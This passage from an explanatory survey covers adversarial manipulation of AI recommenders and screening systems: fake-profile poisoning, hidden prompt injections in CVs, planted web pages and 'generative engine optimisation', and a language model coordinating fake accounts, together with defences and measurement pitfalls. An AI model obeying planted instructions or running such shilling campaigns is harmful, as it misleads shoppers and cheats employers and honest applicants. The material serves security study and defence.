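# Adversarial manipulation of AI recommendations and automated decisions: attacks, defences and security standards

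## What does it mean to manipulate an AI recommendation or decision?

AI systems recommend products, answer questions, sort job applications, score borrowers and advise doctors. Nearly all of these outputs benefit or harm someone, and some people try to change them for their own gain. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately changing what a system learns, reads or receives so that its output serves the manipulator. Examples include a seller posting invented reviews and a job applicant hiding text in a CV. The field that studies such attacks, adversarial machine learning, is older than chatbots. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that people have been trying to evade spam filters and game recommendation algorithms for decades.

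A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will like and ranks items accordingly. An AI assistant does much the same when someone asks it what to buy. An automated decision is a decision about a person or case that a model makes or largely determines, such as a loan refusal or a CV rejection. The EU AI Act counts CV sorting and credit scoring among its high-risk uses. Manipulating a recommendation mostly hurts the user, who buys a worse product, while manipulating a decision often benefits the person being assessed at the expense of the employer or lender and other applicants.

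### One recommendation and one decision

Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks a shopping assistant which home monitor to buy. The assistant runs on a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting what comes next. It looks up its stored information about the user, searches the web and a shop's catalogue, adds what it finds to the question, and recommends a monitor. In this design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model fetches documents and then answers from them.

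Suppose a company receives 400 applications for one job. Its software extracts the text of each CV, sends it to a model with the job description, and gets back a score. A recruiter reads the top 30, and one applicant comes 31st.

Both cases run through the same stages, and strangers can reach some of them.

| Stage | The monitor | The CV | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Web text, past ratings and purchases | Web text, past hiring decisions | Publish pages or ratings that the developer later collects |
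| Stored data | Notes about the user, catalogue, customer ratings | Applicant database | Add false ratings or entries |
| Retrieved documents | Reviews, product pages, articles | Job description, perhaps a public profile | Write a page that the search returns |
| Input | The shopper's question | The CV itself | Rewrite the CV, visibly or not |
| Model | Language model | Language model or scoring model | Usually nothing, unless the outsider supplies the model |
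| Output | A named favourite | A score and a rank | Usually nothing directly |
| Human user | The shopper | The recruiter | Influence them through the output |

Attacking an AI system through its training data is slower than attacking it through the pages it retrieves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes one way to attack training data. Publishers of training sets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, so an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace what they serve. The attacker then has to wait for a developer to train on the new content, whereas a retrieved page works as soon as the search returns it.

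The CV is the most exposed case. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) points out that the person being assessed supplies the material for the assessment, which reverses the usual relation of trust. Having a recruiter review the top 30 CVs helps less than it might seem, because the recruiter may notice something odd in a manipulated CV but will never see the honest one it pushed down to 31st.

### Integrity, and what falls outside it

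Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker damages. Manipulating recommendations and decisions violates integrity, because the attacker deliberately interferes with a system to make it "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants instead. Attacks on availability stop other people from using the system, and attacks on privacy extract information that the system should keep private. For generative AI, their taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions on what the system may produce.

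The word "deliberate" matters in that definition because an assistant can recommend a poor blood-pressure monitor without any attacker being involved. It may simply be inaccurate, a problem that Vassilev and colleagues put outside their subject. It may be biased, for instance because it learned mostly from buyers with average-sized arms and so favours cuffs that fit other people badly. Or the shop that runs it may have told it to push the shop's own brand. In that last case the system is manipulating its users, but its integrity in the security sense is intact because it is doing what its operator intended. Barach draws a similar boundary for hiring, treating unfair scoring by the employer as a fairness problem and a false claim in plain view on a CV as a problem of truthfulness. These distinctions matter to whoever has to fix the problem, since a more accurate model or a fairer dataset will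 not stop a seller who plants text, and a filter for planted text will not stop a shop from favouring itself.

The line between manipulation and ordinary behaviour is not always clear. Musser and colleagues point out that it is hard to say whether someone who defeats facial recognition by wearing sunglasses is attacking the system or just wearing sunglasses. CVs raise the same difficulty. An applicant who works the job advertisement's keywords into a CV is following ordinary careers advice, but it is less clear how to classify one who pastes the same keywords in white text on a white page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched about 197,000 real CVs from the recruitment-software company hireEZ and found manipulative hidden text in roughly 1% of them. They looked for text that software extracts but a human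 reader cannot see. That test is sensible for CVs but less useful on the open web, where a seller can sway an AI's recommendation with a flattering page that anyone can read.

### Data poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

Data poisoning means planting data in a training set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. In a classic case from 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and users corrupted it so quickly that the company withdrew it in under a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mistrain its spam filter. Both systems kept learning from whatever strangers sent them. Many recommender systems do the same, so attackers can poison them with fake accounts and ratings.

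An evasion attack makes a trained model give the wrong output by altering its input rather than its training. Much of the research concerns changes to images that people don't notice but that make a classifier get them wrong. Attackers outside the laboratory seem to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 as evasion attempts, which relied on cropping, masking and blurring and showed no sign of mathematical optimisation.

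Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction although it came from someone with no authority to instruct it. In the direct form, the attacker is the person using the system. In the indirect form, which matters more for recommendations, a third party puts the text somewhere the system will read it, such as a product page. Vassilev and colleagues observe that indirect injection often harms the system's user.

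Some researchers use the term "prompt injection" more broadly. More than 90% of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found contained no explicit instruction, only things like concealed skill lists and fabricated experience. They call this data injection and classify it as a kind of prompt injection. By the definition above, it is closer to evasion, because the system reads false data as data and scores it. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop a hidden command but would have no effect on a hidden skill list.

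### Why a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Current language models have no barrier between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with an older flaw involving SQL, a language for querying databases. For years, websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into an SQL command, so visitors could type SQL and make the database run it. Programmers eventually fixed this with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database cannot run the text.

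CV screening looks like the same mistake, but the same fix does not work. The employer instructs the model to score the CV against the job requirements, and the CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. A language model receives the employer's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next, given all the earlier ones. Nothing in that calculation gives the employer's tokens a different status from the applicant's. A developer can put markers around the CV and add a warning to treat everything inside them only as material, which helps, but the markers and the warning are more tokens in the same sequence. Training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions also makes the attack less likely to succeed, but the instructions and the CV still arrive in one sequence.

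David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and prefers to call the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Barach describes the same weakness, saying that an injection can work only if some of the applicant's text ends up in the region that the model reads as instructions. In Barach's test, no attack succeeded once the CV was fenced off, but the screener was simulated and its code ignored commands inside the fence. Barach says that real models respect such a fence only partially.

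### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so researchers begin with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

An attacker may want to promote one item, demote a rival's, or win a favourable decision. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such targeted attacks, usually carried out by individual vendors, from attempts by a competing platform to spoil all of a system's recommendations.

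An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model and its training data, to black-box, where they can at most submit queries and see the answers. Grey-box is anything in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but defenders test against it to find the worst case. Defenders also need to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences.

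Capability is what the attacker can change: training data, pages the system will retrieve, the input, or occasionally the model itself. Budget covers money, the number of attempts and the risk of discovery. Wang and colleagues stress that every fake interaction uses some of this budget and must resemble genuine ones.

The job applicant in Zhang and colleagues' threat model has full control of a PDF file and knows in a general way that employers use automated screening, but cannot see or query the employer's system. The seller of a blood-pressure monitor can query a public assistant repeatedly, see which product it ranks first, edit the product's page and ask again. Neither attacker knows the model's internals, but the seller is better placed because it gets feedback on its changes.

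Most of these attacks share a mathematical form. Write *x* for the material that the system *M* would have processed anyway, *d* for the attacker's change, *D* for the set of changes the attacker is able and willing to make, and *y* for the output the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then:

choose *d* in *D* to maximise Pr[ *M*(*x* with *d*) = *y* ]

It is a probability because a language model's output is partly random and because the attacker rarely knows what other inputs the system will receive. For the applicant, *D* might be every PDF that looks unchanged on the page. For the seller, it might be the wording of its own product page plus as many reviews as it can afford. A defender can shrink *D*, for example by accepting reviews only from verified buyers, or make *M* less sensitive to the changes that remain.

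Poisoning adds a layer, since the change alters the system itself. Wang and colleagues write it as two nested problems. Let *R* be the real data and *F* the fake data:

choose *F* to maximise the attacker's gain from the model Θ\*, where Θ\* is the model that fits *R* and *F* together best

To check each candidate *F*, attackers must train a model on it. They usually cannot retrain the victim's model, so they use a substitute model and hope that the result transfers.

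### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output, but this rate is not very informative on its own.

Manipulation has to be measured against a baseline. If an assistant recommends a monitor in 40% of test conversations after the seller edits its page, and recommended it in 38% before, the edit had almost no effect. Barach counts an attack as successful if hidden text raises a CV's score by more than 10 points out of 100, compared with the same CV without that text, or moves the verdict into the most favourable class. An attack also counts if the model follows the planted command. This condition is looser, because a model can follow the command without changing who gets the interview.

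Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, show how much the success rate depends on the model, the wording and the competition. They had two models rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job, all with five years' experience, then added one short sentence to one CV and counted any rise in its rank, compared with the run without the sentence, as a success. A sentence praising the candidate succeeded in 86.2% of rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 7.4% with GPT-4o-mini. A command to rank the candidate first succeeded in 59.7% of rounds with GPT-4o-mini. (If a model ranked ten identical CVs at random, an unaltered one would still rise between two runs 45% of the time, so it matters how stable the ranking was to begin with.) The advantage disappeared as more applicants used the trick, and success rates with DeepSeek-V3.2 approached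 zero once about 80% of the CVs carried the sentence. Neither model is at the frontier now and the pool was tiny, so the percentages will not transfer to a real employer's system, though the dependence on these three factors probably will.

The number of attempts matters just as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported 89% success for one method of getting a chatbot to break its rules and 31% for another. The first method had 392 tries at each request and was counted as successful if its best-looking response succeeded, while the second had only one try. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, because 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

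The right way to count successes depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An applicant sends one CV per vacancy, so only the success rate for a single try matters, and a 1% rate is almost useless. A seller whose page reaches a million shoppers' conversations would benefit greatly from an extra 1%.

Someone or something also has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each give way to exactly half of all attacks, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system, which gets a measured rate of 60%, and mostly misses on the other, which gets 46% and so looks clearly safer even though the true rates are the same.

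### Why ordinary security fits badly

Manipulating an AI recommendation or decision differs at nearly every step from a typical computer security breach, in which an intruder finds a flaw in the software and breaks in, and the maker then issues a patch.

People can often manipulate these systems without breaking in. A seller can post a review through the same form as every other customer, and an applicant can upload a CV because the employer asked for one. Passwords and access controls don't prevent this, because the systems are meant to read what strangers send. The defender has to judge the content, and mistaking honest content for manipulation harms the reviewer or applicant who sent it.

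AI vulnerabilities often cannot be patched either. Musser and colleagues trace them to the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so developers have no faulty line of code to fix and can seldom predict a weakness before training ends. Fixing it may require retraining the model, which is expensive and sometimes worsens results on legitimate inputs, or may be impossible. Weaknesses also appear and disappear as developers update a model with new data, and a fix for one version may not work on the next. Musser and colleagues' report came from a workshop held in 2022, before the chatbot boom, where participants expected organisations to knowingly keep vulnerable systems running. That expectation still looks right. David C now advises treating prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and says a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation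 cannot tolerate that risk.

The same article recommends restricting what the model may do, to limit the damage. For example, an assistant should have no access to privileged tools while it reads email from strangers. This is sound advice for software that acts on someone's behalf, but it gives much less protection to a ranking or a score. An email assistant without permission to send messages can still summarise them. In CV screening, the attacker wants to change the score itself, and the employer cannot stop the model from producing scores without switching the screener off.

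## How do fake accounts and ratings distort recommender systems?

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings, clicks or purchases of people with similar histories. The method needs no information about the items themselves. If two customers rated thirty films similarly, the system can recommend to one a film that the other loved. A seller who wants a product recommended to more people can therefore create fake customer accounts that rate it highly. This is called a fake-profile attack, or shilling.

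When Lam and Riedl (2004) wrote *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Amazon had already found people abusing its recommenders at least twice, and eBay was dealing with users who bought good feedback from one another.

### How two accounts can move a prediction

The simplest kind of collaborative filtering predicts how a customer would rate an item from the ratings of similar users, called neighbours. The system compares the customer's past ratings with everyone else's and gives each of the other users a similarity score. It then takes the most similar users who have rated the item and averages their ratings, giving more weight to the more similar users.

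Suppose a shop does this for the blood-pressure monitor and uses three neighbours. Their similarities to the customer are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and they rated the monitor 2, 3 and 2 out of 5. The prediction is

(0.8 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.6 × 2) / (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) = 4.9 / 2.1 ≈ 2.33

so the shop is unlikely to recommend it. The seller now creates two accounts whose histories give them a similarity of 0.9, and both rate the monitor 5. The system still uses only three neighbours, so the fakes displace the people with similarities of 0.7 and 0.6:

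(0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.8 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8) = 10.6 / 2.6 ≈ 4.08

Nobody has changed their mind about the monitor. Two honest opinions have just stopped counting.

### What goes into a fake profile

An attacker chooses a target item and creates fake profiles that all give it the highest rating to promote it, or the lowest to demote it. Each profile also rates filler items, only so that the account resembles a real customer's. The attacker decides how many profiles to create, enters the ratings and waits for the system to update.

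The fillers produce a similarity of 0.9, and attackers put most of their ingenuity into them. Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 fake users to a set of film ratings. Their crudest fakes rated every film in the system, with random scores centred on 3.6. The fakes rated everything because well-tuned systems discount the similarity between two people who have few items in common. But such profiles are conspicuous, since real users in MovieLens-100K, a public set of film ratings that researchers often use, rated an average of only 106 of the 1,682 films.

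Later attacks needed fewer resources. In an average attack, fake accounts give each filler item a score close to that item's average. A bandwagon attack adds top scores for a few very popular items, because many real customers like those too. A segmented attack picks items popular with a particular group, such as horror fans, to get the target item recommended to that group.

Where users give ratings, an attacker can demote an item simply by giving it low scores. But many systems record only clicks or purchases, so the attacker has to promote several rival items until the target drops off the list, which takes more fake activity.

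Fake ratings may also skew real ones. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people who saw a manipulated prediction for an item tended to rate it closer to that prediction. Those ratings come from honest accounts, so they would remain even if the fake ratings were later removed.

### Choosing the ratings by optimisation

Larger recommenders often use matrix factorisation instead of looking up neighbours. The system gives each user *u* a short list of numbers *x*ᵤ and each item *i* a list *y*ᵢ, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, written *x*ᵤ · *y*ᵢ. It chooses these numbers so that the predictions fit the known ratings. A fake profile can pull the target item's numbers towards those of many real users, but it can't displace a neighbour as it could in a neighbour-based system.

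The attacker's task then becomes a specific case of the two nested problems that Wang and colleagues describe. With *R* and *F* again for the real and fake ratings, and *t* for the target, the problem is:

choose *F* to maximise the hit rate of *t* under Θ\*

where Θ\* minimises Σ (rating − *x*ᵤ · *y*ᵢ)² + λ (Σ |*x*ᵤ|² + Σ |*y*ᵢ|²) over *R* and *F* together

The hit rate is the share of real users whose recommendations, usually their top ten, include the target. The λ term keeps the model's parameters small so that the model does not fit noise in the data. The attacker may create at most *m* profiles with at most *n* fillers each.

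Nobody can find the most effective fake profiles exactly at a realistic scale. In a dataset from the review site Yelp with 25,229 businesses, there are more than 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 20 filler items for a single profile, and testing each would mean retraining the model. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) therefore approximated the solution. They built one fake user at a time, let ratings take any value instead of whole numbers, and replaced the hit rate with a smooth function that a computer can improve in small steps. They also concentrated on the 400 real users with the most influence on the target's predicted ratings. They used the optimised scores only to choose the 20 fillers, then drew the fillers' actual ratings at random around each item's average so that the profile looked ordinary.

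Their derivation also gives a reason why obscure items are easier to promote. If *z* is the fake user's list of numbers, a small increase in that user's rating of item *i* moves *y*ᵢ by roughly

(λ*I* + Σ *x*ᵤ*x*ᵤᵀ + *zz*ᵀ)⁻¹ *z*

per unit of rating, where *I* is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the real users who rated the item. Each additional real rater enlarges the matrix, whose inverse then shrinks, so the same fake rating has less effect.

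On the Yelp data, adding about 58 fake accounts, equal to 0.5% of the 11,534 real users, raised the average hit rate of ten randomly chosen targets from 0.15% to 22.6%. On Amazon music ratings, the same share of fake accounts raised it from 0.17% to 15.2%. These figures are close to a worst case because the attackers knew every rating and the model's settings. The attack was less effective, but still worked, when attackers saw only some of the ratings.

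*Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) adapts the method to systems like the one in the worked example. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) adapts it to neural networks, using a substitute model that imitates how the recommender would behave after a successful attack. Other attacks use models trained to generate whole profiles, in some cases by training one network to produce fakes and another to distinguish them from real users. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. In tests on three datasets and five recommenders, it reports stronger promotion than earlier attacks and fakes that were harder to detect.

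### Fake customers simulated by language models

Learned attacks usually need real users' ratings to imitate, and shops do not share these. An attacker can collect public reviews, but that takes time and misses customers who never post one. A language model can describe the typical buyer of a curved gaming monitor in some detail without this data.

In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to invent people who would plausibly want the target item, based on its title and category. Each person had an age, a job, interests and reviewing habits. Simulating each person in turn, the model chose suitable items from batches, then rated and reviewed them while keeping a memory of earlier choices. Its reviews of other products also mentioned features they shared with the target. A recommender that uses review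 text might then infer that people who like those products would like the target too.

The attack added simulated users equal in number to 5% of the real users in three small Amazon datasets. Against a matrix-factorisation recommender for books, they raised the target's predicted rating by 0.74 points, compared with 0.65 for the best hand-made attack. Their hit rate on books was 18.91%, almost the same as the older segmented attack's 18.86%, and on pet supplies it was lower, at 9.3% compared with 11.6%. Against a neural recommender, the segmented attack did badly and the simulated users did best on all three datasets. So their main advantage over a good hand-made attack is that they work more consistently.

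*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one language model coordinates a group of fake users, giving each a role in every round. Some test how the system responds, some rate ordinary items as cover, some promote the target item and others do nothing. The model tracks where the target ranks in the lists shown to its own accounts, and slows down or swaps accounts when progress stalls. A campaign of 18 rounds took about 24 minutes.

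On MovieLens-100K, the coordinated attack raised the hit rate of unpopular films from 0.18% to 4.0%, while the best rival attack using language models reached 1.4%. Coordination alone may not explain that lead, which narrowed in another comparison in the same paper. When each method used Claude Opus 4.5, the coordinated attack reached 4.2% and the best rival 3.5%.

| Attack | Data and recommender | What the attacker can see | Fakes as share of real users | Hit rate before | Hit rate after |
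| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised profiles (Fang and colleagues) | Yelp, matrix factorisation | All ratings and the model | 0.5% | 0.15% | 22.6% |
| Simulated users (Gu and colleagues) | Amazon books, matrix factorisation | Public item information | 5% | Not reported | 18.9% |
| Coordinated users (Nguyen and colleagues) | MovieLens-100K, matrix factorisation | Existing ratings and its own accounts' recommendations | Not stated for this result; 0.5–3% in a separate test | 0.18% | 4.0% |

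The datasets, targets and attackers all differ, so the table is not a ranking. It does suggest that language models have mainly reduced the inside knowledge and preparation an attacker needs, rather than simply making newer attacks more powerful.

A recommender may run on a language model. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who promotes items in such a system with a few fake accounts, without seeing the platform's instructions to the model. A seller could also alter an item's description, which matters more when a language model processes it.

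### Finding the fake accounts

One defence is to detect fake accounts and delete them before training. Fang and colleagues tested this against their own attack. They calculated six statistics from each user's ratings and trained a classifier on 800 fake and 800 real users. They then removed every user it flagged and retrained the recommender.

With fakes at 0.5% on Yelp, filtering reduced the target's hit rate from 22.6% to 4.7%, still far more than the item would get without the attack. With fakes at 5%, the hit rate fell only from 68% to 45%. Filtering worked better against a cruder attack with 0.5% fakes, reducing the hit rate from 16.2% to 0.6%, because the attack's fillers looked less natural. The test favoured the defender, who had hundreds of labelled examples of the attack being used.

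Fake accounts are harder to detect when most accounts are real. On a platform with 100,000 accounts, 1% of them fake, a detector might catch 90% of the fakes and wrongly flag 2% of the real accounts.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake | 1,000 | 900 |
| Real | 99,000 | 1,980 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,880 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 flagged accounts (about 31%) are fake. If the platform deletes every flagged account, it removes more than two honest customers for every fake account.

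Published detection scores can hide this problem because the test sets contain far too many fakes. Nguyen and colleagues report the accuracy, precision and recall of five detectors, and together these figures imply that roughly a third to a half of the accounts tested for MovieLens-100K were fake. A precision of 90% on such a set is a poor guide to precision on a platform where one account in a hundred is fake.

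The same arithmetic raises doubts about their headline result. One detector caught 92% of the fakes from an older learned attack but only 34.5% of the coordinated ones. The reported scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about 5% of real users in the first case and 58% in the second. That difference is hard to explain, because real users should look much the same in both tests. The coordinated fakes probably are harder to catch, but the exact numbers are doubtful.

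A platform can reduce false alarms by checking flagged accounts a second time. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first screens users with behavioural tests that need little computation, so that the language model used for the second check runs on fewer accounts. The model assesses whether the items a suspicious user chose make sense together, given their titles and descriptions. In the example above, suppose the second check also catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real accounts, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would leave 810 fakes and about 40 real customers flagged, so 95% of the flagged accounts would be fake, but 190 of the 1,000 fakes would now escape. Li and colleagues report good results against six kinds of attack and against some that the detector had not seen before. Simulated users are difficult for this approach, however, because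 their creators have them choose items that suit an invented personality, so the two checks may make the same mistakes.

Looking for automated behaviour will also become less useful as honest customers let AI agents shop and post reviews for them. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of the AI-agent social network Moltbook, finds that agents' behaviour reveals less about individual taste than people's does. It recommends that platforms identify agents and leave their data out of training. That might improve recommendations for everyone else, but platforms still would not know which agents belong to a dishonest seller.

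### Training a recommender to tolerate fakes

Since some fakes will get through, developers also try to make the model less sensitive to them. Wang and colleagues describe methods in which several models correct one another, or in which the system gives less weight to training examples it is less confident in.

Another option is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly calculates the small change that would most damage the model's predictions and trains the model to predict well despite it. This requires extra computation at every training step. The technique comes from classifiers, where an attacker slightly alters an input. Adding a few dozen fake customers is a rather different attack, so it is uncertain how much adversarial training lowers a promoted item's hit rate. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *PORE* that such methods offer no guarantee, so an attacker who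 knows the defence can design new ratings to get around it.

*PORE* uses a form of robust aggregation, replacing the single recommender with a vote among many. Each recommender learns from a small random sample of users, and the system recommends the items with the most votes. If there are few fake users, many of the samples contain none. For example, if three fake users are added to the 943 real ones in MovieLens-100K, a random sample of 200 users contains none of the fakes about 49% of the time. Smaller samples are more likely to contain no fakes, but they give each recommender less data to learn from.

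This design allows certified robustness, a proof that holds whatever ratings the fake users give. Jia and colleagues call a system (*e*, *r*)-provably robust for a user if at least *r* of the user's *N* recommendations stay the same whenever there are at most *e* fake users. The proof holds even if each fake user rates every item and the attacker knows everything about the system. The researchers calculate the most that *e* fake users could shift the votes, then check which items would still be recommended.

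The vote has little effect on accuracy. On MovieLens-100K, 33.1% of an ordinary recommender's top ten were films the user had rated, compared with 33.3% for the vote. On a dataset ten times as large, the figures were 27.0% for the ordinary recommender and 26.3% for the vote. But the vote needs much more computation, because *PORE* trains 100,000 recommenders by default. The guarantee also shrinks as the number of fakes grows, and can disappear.

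A more basic problem for shops is that the guarantee covers attacks that try to spoil recommendations in general, while a dishonest seller needs only one place in the list. A proof that nine of the ten recommendations will stay the same still leaves room for the monitor. Jia and colleagues recognise this and leave promotion to future work, which would aim to limit how many real users could be shown the target. Their calculation also assumes that the starting ratings contain no fakes, which isn't true of a platform already under attack.

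### From film ratings to real platforms

In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks* (2017), researchers at Iowa State University also attacked live services: YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They targeted "people who viewed this also viewed" lists, which depend on how often people visit two pages together. Without needing any ratings, their software opened the target's page and another item's page one after the other, thousands of times, to try to get the target onto the other item's list.

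After three weeks, the attack had worked on more than half of the YouTube videos the researchers had selected. Promoted restaurants on Yelp appeared on more than 20 other restaurants' lists on average, and on LinkedIn each target gained about 15 appearances. eBay was harder to manipulate, partly because it gave much more weight to registered users and did not show how popular each item was. The researchers disguised their location with a service that cost about $10 a month. They measured appearances in lists, not sales, and avoided very popular videos because they could not produce enough fake visits to affect them.

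Attackers may not need fake accounts to distort recommendations. A study co-authored by Sushil Jajodia describes how an attacker who can alter unencrypted web pages in transit could make a reader's browser visit chosen items on YouTube, Yelp or the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The visits come from real people's accounts, so a search for fake accounts would miss them.

These live tests support the coordinated attack's assumption that attackers can get feedback from a real recommender, which Gu and colleagues say is rare. The Iowa State researchers got enough feedback by checking whether the target had appeared on public lists. But their results are old, and they doubted whether the attack would work on the deep-learning recommender that YouTube was then introducing. Current commercial systems also use many more signals than shared visits.

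Laboratory results are also hard to scale up because fake accounts equal to 0.5% of users meant 58 accounts on the Yelp dataset, but would mean 500,000 on a platform with 100 million customers. That comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty of an attack, because a seller doesn't have to outnumber all the platform's customers. An obscure blood-pressure monitor may have a dozen real ratings, and Fang and colleagues' formula suggests that the number of people who rated the item matters a great deal. Customers with short histories are also easier to influence. Gu and colleagues found higher hit rates among the least active fifth of users, and a shop has many more customers with short histories than a film-rating site whose typical member has rated a hundred titles.

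Cost may protect platforms better than any of the algorithms. The Iowa State researchers did not attack Amazon's purchase-based lists because they would have had to buy the products. Suppose a shop counts ratings only from verified buyers and the average product costs $10. Then 58 profiles with 20 fillers and one target each would cost about $12,000, although the seller would get back part of what it spent on its own product. This would deter someone selling a few monitors a week, but perhaps not a large brand. The rule would also exclude ratings from honest customers who bought the monitor somewhere else.

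## How can text on web pages and product listings change what a language model recommends?

A language model recommends products based on text about them, so a dishonest seller can mislead it just by adding text to a web page or product listing that the model reads. Misleading a recommender that learns from ratings requires fake accounts and sometimes purchases.

Before recommending a blood-pressure monitor, the assistant fetches web pages or catalogue listings. Software copies their text into the model's context, which is all the input the model receives when it writes its answer. The copied text can be a whole page or only a short snippet from the search results.

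In some systems, a fast keyword search picks perhaps 100 candidate texts and a language model then reorders them. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ranking methods. A pairwise ranker compares two texts at a time, a listwise ranker puts a whole list in order, and a setwise ranker repeatedly picks the best of a small group. As in CV screening, a candidate text can contain instructions to the model that ranks it.

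Much of the text that these systems process comes from people their operators don't know. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected ten search results for each of 225 product queries in Chinese. For 52% of the queries, the top result was on a forum, blog platform or similar site where any account holder can publish.

The seller's problem is a version of the general one for all these attacks. Write *q* for the shopper's question, *w*₁ to *w*ₖ for the retrieved pages, *t* for the seller's product and *d* for the change the seller makes to one page, *w*ⱼ. The seller's aim is to:

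choose *d* to maximise Pr[*w*ⱼ reaches the model] × Pr[*M*(*q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ⱼ with *d*, …, *w*ₖ) names *t* first, given that *w*ⱼ reaches it]

Nearly all the experiments measure only the second factor, because the researchers give the model the altered page directly and record what it recommends. If the page changes the recommendation half the time but reaches the model for only one shopper in ten, the seller succeeds with one shopper in twenty.

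### The wristband that did not exist

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV used its annual consumer-rights gala to expose abuse of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that AI answers mention or favour it. According to the China Media Project, an industry insider helped CCTV's reporters test this by making up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, in an afternoon.

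He used a GEO system called Liqing, which posted two promotional articles to accounts he had prepared. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* recounts that two hours later he asked an AI model about the Apollo-9 and it quoted the articles' false claims. That is not very surprising, since no honest page about the Apollo-9 existed. Over the next three days he published 11 more articles, including fake expert reviews, industry rankings and customer testimonials. He then asked major models to recommend a smart health bracelet, without naming one, and two of them listed the Apollo-9 prominently. TechRepublic's *China Probe* notes that the broadcast did not identify the two chatbots. One demonstration cannot give a success rate, but the baseline is zero, because no assistant would have recommended the Apollo-9 without the planted articles.

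This kind of service is cheap. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites one provider that charged CNY3,600 (about $522) per quarter for one keyword and promised to get the client's name into several models' recommendation lists within seven working days.

Two days after the gala, Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) reported warnings from regulators and experts. The trade continued, and three months later Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the exposé had made the service better known and that vendors now preferred terms such as "source management". Wang Dingtao, who follows the industry for a trade alliance, told the newspaper how vendors usually work. A vendor agrees on target platforms and keywords with the client, writes the content and places it. It asks the assistants the same questions before and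 after, and the job counts as delivered if the brand was missing before and appears afterwards. One vendor said it pays for articles on news sites because models give them more weight, and uses self-publishing accounts to publish cheaply in bulk and to place material that news sites reject.

### Planted instructions

The most direct way to bias a recommendation is to tell the model what to recommend. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested this on the public services Bing Copilot and Perplexity in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024; conference version 2025), using 50 web pages they built for invented cameras, books and news outlets. When they asked Bing Copilot to choose between invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, it recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time. After they hid an instruction on the invented cameras'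 pages, that rose to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

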